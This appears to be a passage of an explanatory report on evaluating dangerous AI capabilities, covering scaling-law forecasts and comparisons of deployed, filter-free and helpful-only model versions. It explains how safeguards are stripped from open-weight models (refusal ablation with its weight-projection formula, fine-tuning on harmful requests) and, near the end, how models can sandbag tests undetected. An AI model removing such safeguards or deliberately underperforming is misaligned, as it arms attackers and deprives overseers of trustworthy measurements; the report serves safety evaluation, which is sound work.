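| 10^24 | 5% | 0.053 | −2.94 |
| 10^25 | 12% | 0.136 | −1.99 |
| 10^26 (forecast) | 26% | 0.352 | −1.04 |

The log-odds of success rise by about 0.95 with each tenfold increase in compute, which multiplies the odds by about 2.6. One more tenfold increase brings the success rate to 26%. Adding the last gain of 7 percentage points instead would give 19%. The error would grow at the next step, where the log-odds method gives 48% and adding another 7 points gives 26%.

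The evenly spaced log-odds make this forecast look more precise than it is. If each success rate came from 100 independent attempts, the 2% figure would be based on two successes, and the 95% interval for the forecast would run from about 9% to 56%. With 1,000 attempts per model, the interval would run from 19% to 34%, which is barely narrow enough to rule out the simpler forecast. Neither interval accounts for a possible change in the trend.

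The formula also needs adjusting for some tests. On multiple-choice questions with four options, the curve should start at 25%, the score expected from random guessing. If the test's answer key has errors, the curve should level off below 100%.

Forecasters often work in two steps, predicting loss from compute and then success from loss. The first step is usually more reliable. The second works because models with the same loss tend to have similar abilities even when their sizes differ. But Lourie, Cho and colleagues warn that this holds only while the training data stay the same.

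### OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-4

The best-known forecasts of this kind come from OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). Shortly after starting to train GPT-4, OpenAI forecast its final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. OpenAI measured the loss on its internal code, which was not in the training data, and the forecast was very accurate.

OpenAI also forecast GPT-4's results on HumanEval, a test of writing short Python functions, from models with at most a thousandth of its compute. It used the formula

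−(average of log pass rate) = αC^(−k)

where the pass rate is the share of attempts that solve a problem. A pass rate of zero has no logarithm, so OpenAI used only problems that every model had solved at least once in a large number of attempts. It set aside the 15 hardest problems, sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty and registered its forecasts before training finished. The forecast for the third-easiest group was very accurate. Those for the other groups were almost as good, except that GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest.

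OpenAI's GPT-4 forecasts extrapolated much further than most later ones, but only for problems that small models could already sometimes solve. An evaluator worried about new dangerous abilities cares more about the kind of problem OpenAI excluded, which small models couldn't solve. Outsiders also couldn't repeat the work, because OpenAI withheld GPT-4's size and training compute.

The report includes a task, Hindsight Neglect, on which extrapolating from smaller models would have given the wrong prediction. Models have to judge whether a bet was sensible when it was made, whatever its outcome. Among OpenAI's earlier models, the larger ones did worse than the smaller ones, but GPT-4 reversed the decline. If larger models in a family do worse at a dangerous task, an evaluator shouldn't assume that the next one will do worse still.

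### Sudden jumps and the choice of metric

Some abilities seem to appear suddenly as models get larger. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so extrapolating from the smaller models' results would not have predicted it. For example, GPT-3 models scored close to zero on a set of arithmetic problems until they reached 13 billion parameters.

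Experts have misread such flat trends. On a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, even the largest GPT-3 model did no better than guessing when its prompt contained one example. GPT-3's developers suggested that its architecture or training objective might be the cause, and proposed training a different kind of model. Google's PaLM later beat chance without those changes. Its training took about 2.5 × 10^24 operations, roughly eight times as many as GPT-3's.

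Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argue in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the jumps come mostly from how researchers score the answers. Suppose a task needs L correct tokens in a row and the model gets each one right with probability q. If the tokens are independent, the chance of a fully correct answer is about q^L.

| Chance of getting each token right | 1-token answer | 5-token answer | 20-token answer |
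|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 3% | 0.0001% |
| 70% | 70% | 17% | 0.08% |
| 90% | 90% | 59% | 12% |

The model improves steadily in every column, but an evaluator with 100 problems that need 20-token answers would probably see scores of 0, 0 and about 12.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested this explanation on GPT-3 and related models. The models improved smoothly with size when the researchers counted wrong digits in sums instead of marking each whole answer right or wrong. Even the smallest models scored above chance under the strict marking when the researchers used many more test problems. They also examined claims of emergence on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, and found that over 92% involved metrics that checked either whether the answer matched exactly or whether the model's top choice among several options was correct. They then made image-processing networks appear to gain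 abilities suddenly by choosing strict metrics.

Metrics don't explain every case. Wei and colleagues had already noticed that loss on six BIG-Bench tasks improved while the scores were still near chance, but they could not predict from this when the scores would rise. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) measured the probability that models assigned to the correct answer on two multiple-choice exams. Even this continuous measure stayed flat until the pretraining loss fell below a certain level.

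There are also theoretical reasons to expect some real jumps. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes an information-retrieval task that a model cannot solve without a minimum number of layers, however researchers score it. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports abrupt changes in several continuous measures at once, including the distribution of word lengths. These examples show that jumps can be real, but dangerous abilities in large models may not appear the same way. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness of emergence as contested.

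A smooth metric helps a forecaster only if it gives a warning. An exploit that is 95% correct is useless to an attacker, so a metric that gives partial credit may not track the danger. But if the probability of writing a correct exploit has been rising steadily from one in a million, an evaluator who can measure it will see the danger coming. Measuring it usually requires token probabilities as well as the text of the replies. The evaluator also has to choose the metric before the jump happens, which is much harder than finding one afterwards that makes the jump look smooth.

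### How often forecasts work, and how far ahead

A forecast of average performance can be accurate even when forecasts for individual tasks are poor, because errors in opposite directions partly cancel. *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks* (Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues, 2024) predicted the average error over 17 tasks for models with more than 20 times the compute of those used to fit its formula.

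Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, looked separately at each of the 46 tasks in Gadre and colleagues' data. Performance improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell on only 18 of them (39%). On the others, it got worse with scale, rose and fell, fluctuated too much to forecast, showed no trend, or improved suddenly.

Researchers who compare models trained on different data need to measure loss on a common text, and the choice of text sometimes changed which training data looked better. When Lourie, Hu and Cho measured loss on C4, a collection of web text, models trained on the RedPajama dataset seemed to improve sooner on a conversational question-answering test than models trained on C4. When they measured loss on computer code, the models trained on C4 seemed to improve sooner.

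They also compared two research groups' results on ten tasks that both groups had used. On a test of common-sense reasoning, the scores of one group's models rose and fell while the other's followed a clean trend, perhaps partly because the groups gave different numbers of answer options. On a reading test, one group's models showed no trend because their losses were too close together. The other group's models covered a wider range of losses and showed a clearer trend.

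The 39% figure is a poor guide to how often forecasts of dangerous abilities would fail, because it comes from ordinary academic tests and one research group's models. Larger models might scale more predictably on tasks that small ones can barely attempt. Still, the result shows that a good trend on one test is weak evidence for another, so evaluators need to check each ability for a trend.

In *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) measured how far ahead they could forecast scores on tasks where a model has to write out an answer. They used Pythia, a public family of eight models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, and tested every checkpoint on 128 school mathematics problems and 128 competition problems. They then set the largest model aside, fitted their formula to those trained with less compute, and compared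 the forecast with the largest model's real score. They repeated this with different compute limits on the models used for fitting, to see how the error changed with the gap in compute.

Forecasts on the school problems became reliable only when the fit included a model with at least about a hundredth of the target's compute. The error then levelled off at about 10% of −log(pass rate). For a true pass rate of 5%, that error would give a forecast of 3.7% or 6.7%, which would be close enough for many decisions. When the evaluator had only smaller models, the errors grew and the fitted formula became unstable.

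A formula with separate terms for parameters and training tokens fitted the existing models better than one using compute alone, but was not significantly better at forecasting the largest. An evaluator who judges a formula only by how well it fits the models already tested may therefore trust it too much.

### When the small models always fail

If every small model scores zero, evaluators have no trend to extend. The simplest remedy is to run each problem many more times, since a rare success usually won't appear in only a few runs.

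Evaluators can also use token probabilities to calculate how likely a model is to write a known correct solution. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues found that the relationship between this probability and the pass rate was stable over about five orders of magnitude of compute, compared with about two for their other formulas. Evaluators would still have to predict this probability before they could forecast the pass rate of a model that doesn't exist yet, and a new kind of attack may have no known correct solution to measure.

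Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, used fine-tuning instead. They describe a model's score with the formula

score = A × max(E − L, 0) + B

where L is the model's pretraining loss and B is its score from guessing. The score stays at B until the loss falls below E, then rises. Fine-tuning moves E to a higher loss, so weaker models begin to succeed, and more training examples move it further.

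The researchers fine-tuned checkpoints from the OpenLLaMA family, which has models with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters, on different amounts of data D. They then fitted

E(D) = k × log(D)^α + c

and followed the curve back to the handful of examples that would fit in a prompt. This gives the loss at which prompting alone should start to work. They tested the method on four benchmarks where larger models had already passed that point, without using those models in the fit. The forecasts came within 0.1 nats (the unit of loss with natural logarithms) on all four. In some cases, the method predicted the jump from models with a quarter of the compute needed to reach it.

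A fourfold lead in compute is much smaller than OpenAI's thousandfold one, but OpenAI forecast performance on problems that its small models could already solve sometimes, while Snell and colleagues began with models that did no better than guessing. If a developer increases compute tenfold from one model to the next, a fourfold lead may give warning only when training is well under way. The method also needs training examples of the dangerous task, and it predicts when models will start to succeed but not how good they will become.

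### Using public models instead of a family

Without a family from the developer, an outsider can compare public models from many companies. Ruan and colleagues (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, try to do this without treating all the models as members of one family. They assume that scores on many standard tests reflect a few underlying abilities, and that developers differ only in how efficiently they turn compute into those abilities. In a simplified version with one ability S,

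S = θ_f × log C + ν_f

where θ_f and ν_f are different for each family f. The success rate on a harder task then follows an S-shaped curve in S. An evaluator can estimate S for a new model from its public test scores, without knowing its compute.

Ruan and colleagues found that several abilities thought to emerge suddenly followed smooth curves, which they could predict from smaller models. They could also use the scores of models such as GPT-4 on simpler tests to predict how well those models would act as agents, which carry out tasks in several steps.

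This approach needs little from developers, but it relies on public scores measuring the same thing for every model, which they often don't. OpenAI included part of the training set for GSM8K, the school mathematics test, in GPT-4's pretraining data, so GPT-4's 92% on that test is not directly comparable with the scores of models not trained on such problems. OpenAI also found that parts of BIG-Bench had accidentally got into the training data, and left that benchmark out of its results.

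The underlying abilities used in a forecast may also not include the one that matters. A developer can filter text on biological threats out of the training data, as O'Brien and colleagues did, without making a model worse at ordinary tests. A forecast from that model's general scores would overestimate how much it knew about those threats. Such a forecast would also underestimate the hacking ability of a model with unusually good training in hacking.

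Comparing models by size alone can also mislead forecasters. DeepMind's Chinchilla and Gopher used similar amounts of training compute, but Chinchilla had a quarter of the parameters and trained on more text. Both did much better than guessing on a broad exam, so someone who looked only at parameters might conclude that the size needed to do so had fallen by three-quarters. Some providers also serve compressed versions of their models. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) notes that heavy compression can make performance collapse suddenly, and that larger models withstand more of it. A forecaster who compares compressed models may therefore mistake damage to the smaller ones for rapid improvement with size.

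Distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one's outputs, causes the opposite mistake. The small model looks unusually capable for its training compute because that figure excludes the compute used to train the larger model. Suppose distillation raised the smallest model in the worked example from 2% to 6%. A straight line through the new log-odds would make progress look slower and give a forecast of 14% at 10^26 operations instead of 26%, even though the next large model would be just as dangerous. Companies sometimes distil the smaller models in a product range from larger ones, so three sizes of one product don't necessarily form a useful family.

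### Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning

In 2023, forecasters could often ignore what happened after pretraining. OpenAI reported that the base version of GPT-4 and the version trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback did equally well, on average, on multiple-choice exam questions. Ignoring the later stages is much riskier now that more of the gains come from later training and longer reasoning.

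Pretraining compute doesn't capture these gains. Suppose the developer in the worked example gives the next model new reinforcement learning that triples its odds of success. The forecast would rise from 26% to 51% with no change in pretraining compute. An evaluator could estimate the effect by asking the developer to apply the same reinforcement learning to the smaller models. But a small model that never solves a problem receives no useful reward, so the training might not help it even if it would greatly improve a larger model.

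Longer reasoning is easier to study from outside, because the evaluator can often control it. If T is the number of tokens the model may use before answering, a simple formula is

log-odds of success = α + β log C + γ log T

An evaluator can estimate γ by testing each model with several values of T. The formula assumes that extra reasoning helps models of every size equally, which may be wrong. Wei and colleagues report that on mathematical word problems, asking models to reason step by step worked better than asking for the answer directly only above about 10^23 operations. An evaluator who tested only small models at that time would have seen no benefit from reasoning.

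Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues found a similar interaction with repeated attempts. Their formula for the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

−log(pass rate) = E0 + C0 / C^α

With one attempt, α was about 0.12, so ten times as much compute removed 24% of the part that depends on compute. With 10,000 attempts, α was about 0.38 and the same increase removed 58%. E0, the part that more compute can't remove, fell almost to zero by about 100 attempts. Users who can retry many times may therefore benefit more from a larger model than single-attempt scores suggest, so the evaluator should forecast for the number of attempts a realistic attacker could make.

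This result is limited because the Pythia models were not trained with reinforcement learning, and because choosing the best of many independent attempts is different from a long chain of reasoning in which the model can correct its mistakes. Forecasts for reasoning models need evidence from a family that went through the same later training, and usually only the developer has such a family.

### What an outsider needs from the developer

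The Pythia model family shows how little outsiders can do with public models. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues chose it because, as far as they knew, it was the only public family with enough model sizes, enough checkpoints and known training token counts. Other families, such as Llama 3 and Qwen 3, lacked the checkpoints or the token counts. Pythia's largest model took about 2.2 × 10^22 operations to train, less than a tenth of GPT-3's total. Even a forecast for a model trained with a hundred times as many operations would fall slightly short of the scale of PaLM, a model from 2022.

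| What the developer provides | How the forecaster uses it |
|---|---|
| At least four sizes, well spaced, the largest with at least a hundredth of the planned model's compute | Fits a trend to some models and checks it on another |
| Compute, parameters and training tokens for each model | Places the models on the graph |
| Checkpoints, with the tokens used up to each one | Adds points between the finished models |
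| Loss for every model on the same text | Separates changes in loss from changes in task success |
| A list of differences in data, distillation and later training | Leaves out models that don't belong on the trend |
| Versions with the same later training, or all without refusal training | Avoids mistaking a difference in refusals for a difference in ability |
| Token probabilities and fine-tuning | Measures abilities that the small models rarely or never show |

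The hundredfold limit comes from small models and school mathematics, so it is only a rough guide. A few widely spaced model sizes are usually more useful than many similar ones. In a 2026 paper, Lourie and colleagues compared two model designs by fitting trends at 4 and 34 million parameters and checking them at 134 million.

Checkpoints can save the cost of training extra models. Snell and colleagues found that OpenLLaMA models of different sizes performed about equally well at the same loss, even after fine-tuning, so checkpoints from one training run could replace separate models. But developers usually lower the learning rate near the end of training, which improves the model, so a checkpoint from halfway through is weaker than a finished model trained with the same compute. When Lourie and colleagues accounted for this by lowering the learning rate in every run, the squared error of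 their forecasts fell by 98%. An evaluator with unfinished checkpoints should therefore plot results against loss instead of compute.

Developers may not want to reveal how much compute they use, but the evaluator needs only the ratios between models. In the worked example, each model has ten times the compute of the one before, so the developer could describe the planned model's compute as 1 and the others' as 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001, and the forecast would be the same. OpenAI presented GPT-4's compute this way in its charts. The evaluator would have to trust the ratios, although an auditor could check them against the company's records without publishing the records.

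Cost is not a major obstacle either. Training three smaller models with a tenth, a hundredth and a thousandth of the main model's compute would add about 11% to the cost of a single training run. Finding good settings for them would add further cost, but much of that work should help the developer plan the main run. The UK government also notes that developers often build such families anyway.

Evaluators should record their forecasts before the larger model finishes training, as OpenAI did for HumanEval. Otherwise they can keep changing the metric or the formula until the trend fits. A recorded forecast is useful even if it is wrong. If the finished model does much better than expected, the developer has found a break in the trend and should rely less on it for the next model. If it does much worse, the evaluator can use fine-tuning to check whether the model is hiding an ability.

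## Using guardrail-free models to tell refusal from inability

A model may refuse a dangerous task or score low on it because it lacks the ability, because it was trained to refuse, or because of a filter. The cause matters when deciding whether to release the model, since getting past the guardrails helps an attacker only if the model has the ability. An evaluator can separate these causes by giving the same test to versions of the model with different guardrails.

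### The paired comparison

The evaluator tests the deployed system first, then the same model with its filters off, then a helpful-only version. Each step removes one kind of guardrail, so a rise in the score shows how many correct answers that guardrail was blocking.

| Versions compared | What differs | What a higher score for the second version suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Deployed system, then the same model with filters off | Input and output filters | The filters were blocking correct answers |
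| Model with filters off, then helpful-only version | Refusal training | The model was refusing tasks it can do |
| Helpful-only version, then base model | All training after pretraining | Later training suppressed knowledge the model once had |

The helpful-only version may still fail because it lacks the ability, was poorly elicited or was given faulty questions. Comparing it with the guardrailed version can't separate these causes, because none of them comes from the guardrails.

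Evaluators need the base model less often, since it may not attempt the task. It is most useful when the developer has trained the finished model to forget a subject, because a helpful-only version may have had the same training. Multiple-choice questions suit a base model best, and a few solved examples in the prompt make an answer the natural continuation of the text.

Everything else has to stay the same when comparing the helpful-only and deployed versions, including the prompts, tools, number of attempts and scoring. If the evaluator spends a month improving prompts for the helpful-only version and a day on the deployed one, some of the difference in their scores will come from the extra work.

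The evaluator also has to sort replies into more categories than right and wrong. A filter's message can look like the model's own refusal, so the developer should supply a record of which component acted. Some replies are neither refusals nor full attempts. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the main safety measure is whether a reply contains anything that OpenAI's policies disallow, so a harmless partial answer passes, as a refusal does. Someone measuring capability would probably mark the same answer wrong, which would understate the model's ability if its safety training had caused it to leave out the rest.

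### A model that refuses 70 questions out of 100

Suppose a deployed model gets 100 questions on a dangerous subject. It refuses 70, answers 20 correctly and 10 incorrectly. Its score is 20%, although 67% of its answers (20 of 30) were correct.

Neither figure measures the model's ability. In the first, every refusal counts as a failure. The second is accurate only if the model would do equally well on the questions it refused, but those may be harder. For example, a request for a complete working procedure is more likely to be refused than a textbook question and is also harder to answer. The model's true score could be anywhere from 20%, if it could answer none of the refused questions, to 90%, if it could answer all of them.

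OpenAI uses the equivalent of the 90% figure for some of its biology tests. The commentary *GPT 6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next* quotes OpenAI's explanation that it counts refusals as successes to get a conservative upper bound. A model's score therefore rises when it refuses more. Astra refused more often than earlier models on some of these tests, and OpenAI attributes the resulting jumps in score mostly to safety training.

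A helpful-only version gives a much better estimate. If it gets 60 questions right, the guardrails were blocking 40 correct answers. The deployed model's score of 20 then reflects its guardrails more than its ability, though even the helpful-only version can't answer the remaining 40 questions. If the helpful-only version gets only 22 right, lack of ability explains nearly all of the low score.

Because both versions answer the same questions, the evaluator can compare them question by question. Let b be the number of questions that only the helpful-only version gets right, and c the number that only the deployed model gets right. For n questions, the difference between the two scores is (b − c)/n, with a standard error of

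√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

Suppose the helpful-only version correctly answers 42 questions that the deployed model missed, and misses 2 that the deployed model got right. The difference is 40 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about 30 to 50. If the helpful-only version scores 22 instead, it might gain 4 questions and lose 2. The difference is then 2 points, with an interval of about −3 to 7, so the guardrails probably lowered the deployed model's score by no more than 7 points.

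To find out which guardrail was responsible, the evaluator needs to test both models with and without filters. Suppose the numbers of correct answers are:

| | Filters on | Filters off |
|---|---|---|
| Model with refusal training | 20 | 35 |
| Helpful-only version | 24 | 60 |

Turning the filters off adds 15 correct answers for the model with refusal training and 36 for the helpful-only version, which has no such training. The first number is smaller because the two guardrails often stop the same requests. An evaluator who tested only the model with refusal training might conclude that the filters were fairly weak, although on their own they stop more than half of the helpful-only version's correct answers.

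Each number also corresponds to a different attacker. Someone who gets around the filters can get 35 correct answers from the model. Someone who uses a fine-tuning service to remove the refusals, but still faces the filters, can get 24. A thief who copies the model and removes its refusal training can get 60.

### Why developers should report both results

Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, argue that neither the guardrail-free result nor the deployed result is enough to guide a decision. They define a pre-mitigation model as one that refuses nothing and is at least about as capable as the finished model on uncontroversial subjects. A post-mitigation model has had safety training, filters or both. The two results together give four cases:

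| Dangerous abilities before mitigation? | Refusals after mitigation | What Bowen and colleagues conclude |
|---|---|---|
| No | Strong | The model is probably safe to offer through an API or as open weights |
| No | Weak | The model may be safe to deploy, but the developer needs better safeguards before building a more capable one |
| Yes | Strong | The model may be safe behind an API if the developer protects the weights and any fine-tuning service |
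| Yes | Weak | The developer needs stronger safeguards before any deployment |

Someone who knew only that a model had strong refusals couldn't tell the first case from the third. Publishing the weights might be reasonable in the first but would clearly be unsafe in the third.

Bowen and colleagues argue that evaluations should help developers and governments plan, as well as show whether a model is safe. A developer might think one good argument for safety is enough, because it hardly matters whether a model refuses if it can't help anyone build a weapon, and its hidden abilities matter less if it refuses reliably. But Bowen and colleagues say both kinds of result are useful for planning. Pre-mitigation results show how much harm a theft or a successful jailbreak could do, and refusal rates on a harmless model show whether the safeguards are likely to work on a more dangerous successor.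 The point about theft and jailbreaks is more convincing, since safeguards can fail after release even if they did well in testing. Refusal rates are only a rough guide to the next model, because the developer will probably train its safeguards again.

The researchers illustrated their argument with four models of the time, although they had no pre-mitigation versions. They estimated each model's ability with about 400 multiple-choice chemistry questions from WMDP, which are harmless enough that models almost never refuse them. They then had GPT-4o rewrite the questions as open-ended requests, kept the 39 that a safety classifier judged dangerous, and measured how often each model complied.

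OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o were 70% to 75% accurate, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 55% and Gemini 1.5 Pro 45%. GPT-4o complied with about half of the dangerous requests, and the others with 10% to 15%. If 60% were the highest acceptable accuracy, both o1 and GPT-4o would exceed it. OpenAI could perhaps still offer o1 through an API while guarding its weights closely, but GPT-4o would need stronger safeguards first. The example shows how to use the two results together, but it is weak evidence about these models, because 10% to 15% of 39 requests is only four to six answers. Bowen and colleagues say their figures are not definitive.

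A review of company reports in early 2025 found that developers rarely published test results from both before and after safety mitigation. OpenAI came closest, with detailed figures for both versions of o1. Anthropic tested a "low-refusal" version of its Claude 3 and 3.5 models for knowledge of weapons, but didn't say how often that version refused and published no results for the finished models. Google tested only the post-mitigation version of Gemini 1.5, even though its cloud service let customers fine-tune the model on any data. It reported that refusals had become more frequent but didn't give a rate.

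Meta publicly described its weapons tests on Llama 3.1 in a single sentence, which didn't specify which version it had tested. Meta also described some cybersecurity tests as "without guardrails", but the models still refused some requests. DeepSeek and Alibaba published no detailed safety evaluations of either kind. Outside evaluators mostly had access to post-mitigation models, so they couldn't supply the missing information.

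### How the safety gap changes with model size

Outsiders can make guardrail-free versions of open-weight models. In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) did this for five Llama 3 models with 1 to 405 billion parameters and five Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion.

They used two methods. The first was supervised fine-tuning on 51 harmful requests with compliant answers. The second, refusal ablation, needs no training. The researchers average a model's activations on harmful prompts and on harmless ones, and subtract one average from the other to get a direction r that is associated with refusing. They then change each weight matrix W that writes to the model's main stream of activations:

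new W = W − (r rᵀ / ‖r‖²) W

After this change, those matrices can't add anything to the activations along r, so the model loses the signal that normally leads to a refusal.

The researchers measured knowledge by accuracy on WMDP. They compared the probabilities the model gave to A, B, C and D as the first token of its reply and took the most likely letter as its answer, so they got an answer even when the model would have refused. An evaluator who has token probabilities but no helpful-only version could do the same with a deployed model, though only for multiple-choice questions.

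They measured compliance with new sets of open-ended harmful requests, including 283 about biological weapons, and used an AI grader to judge whether the model had complied. They defined

effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance rate

The safety gap is how much this product increases when the safeguards are removed. The table shows the biology results for the fine-tuning method, with the products and gaps calculated from the published rates.

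| Model | Accuracy before → after | Compliance before → after | Product before → after | Safety gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 1B | 57% → 57% | 2% → 58% | 0.01 → 0.33 | 0.32 |
| Llama, 3B | 66% → 67% | 3% → 70% | 0.02 → 0.47 | 0.45 |
| Llama, 8B | 73% → 73% | 0% → 73% | 0.00 → 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Llama 3.3, 70B | 82% → 82% | 18% → 78% | 0.15 → 0.64 | 0.49 |
| Llama, 405B | 85% → 85% | 3% → 80% | 0.03 → 0.68 | 0.65 |
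| Qwen, 0.5B | 51% → 45% | 74% → 51% | 0.38 → 0.23 | −0.15 |
| Qwen, 1.5B | 67% → 67% | 75% → 79% | 0.50 → 0.53 | 0.03 |
| Qwen, 7B | 75% → 75% | 43% → 98% | 0.32 → 0.74 | 0.41 |
| Qwen, 32B | 81% → 82% | 20% → 95% | 0.16 → 0.78 | 0.62 |
| Qwen, 72B | 84% → 84% | 21% → 92% | 0.18 → 0.77 | 0.60 |

Accuracy barely changed in most of the models, so their safety training had affected whether they would answer but not their knowledge. Dombrowski and colleagues conclude that the safety gap widens with model size. This broadly holds for both families, though the 70-billion-parameter Llama and the largest Qwen each have a slightly smaller gap than the next-largest model in their family.

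The safety gap widened for different reasons in the two families. Most of the original Llama models refused nearly all harmful requests, so their gap depends mainly on how dangerous they became after their guardrails were removed. Among the original Qwen models, the small ones complied with about three-quarters of harmful requests, while the two largest complied with about a fifth. Much of the widening in the Qwen family comes from the larger models refusing more often. A growing safety gap can therefore reflect better safeguards as well as more dangerous models, so an evaluator should report both products along with the difference between them.

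Some of the growth also came from fine-tuning working better on the larger models. Between the smallest and largest Llama models, accuracy after fine-tuning rose by a factor of about 1.5 and compliance by about 1.4, so greater compliance contributed almost as much to the growth as greater knowledge did. On the 8-billion-parameter Llama, refusal ablation raised compliance to 98%, compared with 73% for fine-tuning. An evaluator who used only fine-tuning would have underestimated how much help an attacker could get from that model.

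The product of accuracy on harmless questions and compliance on dangerous ones is a rough measure. A model that knew nothing but complied with every request would score 0.25 by guessing. Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge that the product would also overestimate the danger if models are worse at answering the dangerous questions. They tested only two model families, neither of which had safeguards designed to survive fine-tuning.

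The researchers also trained the models on safe answers only, many of which were explicit refusals. Fifty of these examples were enough to raise the 8-billion-parameter Llama's compliance with harmful biology requests from 0% to 74%. So if an evaluator fine-tunes a model that refuses, looking for hidden abilities, and its score rises, the training may only have stopped it from refusing. Starting from a helpful-only version largely avoids this problem.

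### Helpful-only results for Claude Opus 5

Developers' own reports now include some helpful-only results. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) describes a test of whether the model could run a social media influence campaign by itself. The model works in a simulation of several platforms, with tools for creating accounts, posting and tracking results, and has to keep a campaign going for several weeks despite account bans and rate limits. It tries to lower turnout and enthusiasm for a particular candidate in one scenario, and to inflame divisions between groups within a country in the other.

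Anthropic ran each scenario eight times at each of three levels of difficulty. It reports the median score at the highest level, out of 32 points:

| Helpful-only version of | Voter suppression | Domestic polarization |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 23.5 | 26.0 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 24.0 | 23.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 21.0 | 24.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 18.5 | 22.0 |

The fully trained versions refused these tasks, and Anthropic gives no scores for them. If a refusal counts as zero, removing the refusals raised Opus 5's score by 23.5 points in one scenario and 26 in the other. The 8.5 and 6 points it still missed reflect limits in its ability or in the elicitation.

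If Anthropic had tested only the finished models, all four would have looked equally incapable. The helpful-only version of Opus 5 scored 2 to 2.5 points higher than that of Opus 4.8, the model it replaced. That is a small difference for eight attempts, and Anthropic doesn't report how much the scores varied. Mythos 5 scored slightly higher than Opus 5 in one scenario and 2.5 points lower in the other, so the order of the top models is uncertain.

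Anthropic concludes that Opus 5 is well below the level needed to run such a campaign alone and would need substantial human direction. Readers can't check this against the scores because Anthropic doesn't say what score would be high enough. A model could score 26 out of 32 (81%) and still fail at a step essential to a real campaign.

Other tests in the system card measure refusals but not ability. Anthropic tested Opus 5 in its coding tool with 61 malicious requests, running each ten times without the additional safeguards the deployed product may have. The model refused 89% of the time. On 112 harmful tasks that involved using a computer, it refused 93.75%, compared with 81.70% for Opus 4.8. These results are useful for assessing the second version in the paired comparison, the model with filters off. But Anthropic gives no helpful-only scores for the same tasks, so readers don't learn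 how much harm the model could do in the cases it didn't refuse.

The system card's introduction also says that the helpful-only version has no safeguards, while the section on influence campaigns says that it has "reduced harmlessness training". If some of that training remained, the model may have held back during parts of the campaign, in which case its scores would understate what it can do. Bowen and colleagues had criticised Anthropic's earlier term, "low-refusal", for the same lack of precision.

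### When a helpful-only version misleads

A helpful-only version may still refuse some requests. Bowen and colleagues made their own by fine-tuning Llama models on 55 harmful requests with detailed answers. Their 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.3 refused only 5% of the requests in AdvBench, a general set of harmful requests, but 21% of the dangerous chemistry questions. An evaluator who had checked only AdvBench would have mistaken many of the chemistry refusals for a lack of knowledge. Evaluators should therefore count refusals on the same test they use to measure ability.

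The helpful-only version may also be better or worse than the deployed model for reasons unrelated to refusal. If the developer makes it in a separate training run, the two versions may differ by chance or because one had more training. If the developer uses an early checkpoint, it will lack later improvements.

Removing refusals from a finished model can also damage it. When Dombrowski and colleagues fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter Llama on harmful requests, its answer quality on ordinary trivia questions fell from 93% to 70%, although its WMDP biology score stayed at 73%. Refusal ablation reduced quality by only one point. Fine-tuning reduced the 405-billion-parameter model's quality by five points, so the damage may be less serious for large models. A multiple-choice test wouldn't have revealed the damage to either model.

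Evaluators can check for such differences by giving both versions harmless questions of similar difficulty, which neither should refuse. Suppose the deployed model gets 80% of these right and the helpful-only version gets 70%. The helpful-only version is 10 points weaker for some other reason. In the earlier example, where the scores on dangerous questions were 20 and 60, the adjusted effect of the guardrails would be

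(60 − 20) − (70 − 80) = 50 points

and the deployed model's underlying ability would be about 70%. This assumes that the weakness affects both kinds of question equally. If the helpful-only version did better than the deployed model on harmless questions, the same calculation would lower the estimate.

Scoring errors can be as large as the effect the evaluator is looking for. In Bowen and colleagues' tests, removing refusals from the smallest Llama cut its refusal rate on dangerous chemistry questions from 74% to 8%, but its accuracy on them also fell, from 15% to 5%. The training may have damaged the model, or the grader may have been unreliable. The original 3-billion-parameter Llama was scored as refusing 84% of the questions and answering 18% correctly, which adds up to more than 100%. The researchers trusted their multiple-choice results more, but those also depend on the method. They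 measured the smallest Llama's accuracy on WMDP chemistry as 22%, while Dombrowski and colleagues got 40% for the same model with a different method.

Silent underperformance is harder to detect than a refusal because the evaluator sees only a wrong answer. A helpful-only version of the model doesn't solve this problem, as Taylor and colleagues showed with their sandbagging models.

Anthropic has looked for this behaviour in transcripts. Thezvi's commentary *Claude Opus 4.6* quotes Anthropic's description of a check on 1,000 transcripts from tests of that model's dangerous capabilities. The transcripts came from the final model, two partly trained versions and a helpful-only version. Another Claude model graded each transcript for refusals, deliberate inaccuracy, low helpfulness and signs that the model had considered any of these. A check like this may miss underperformance that leaves no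 signs in the transcript. OpenAI reports that Astra, when instructed to underperform on tests, could do so without being detected.

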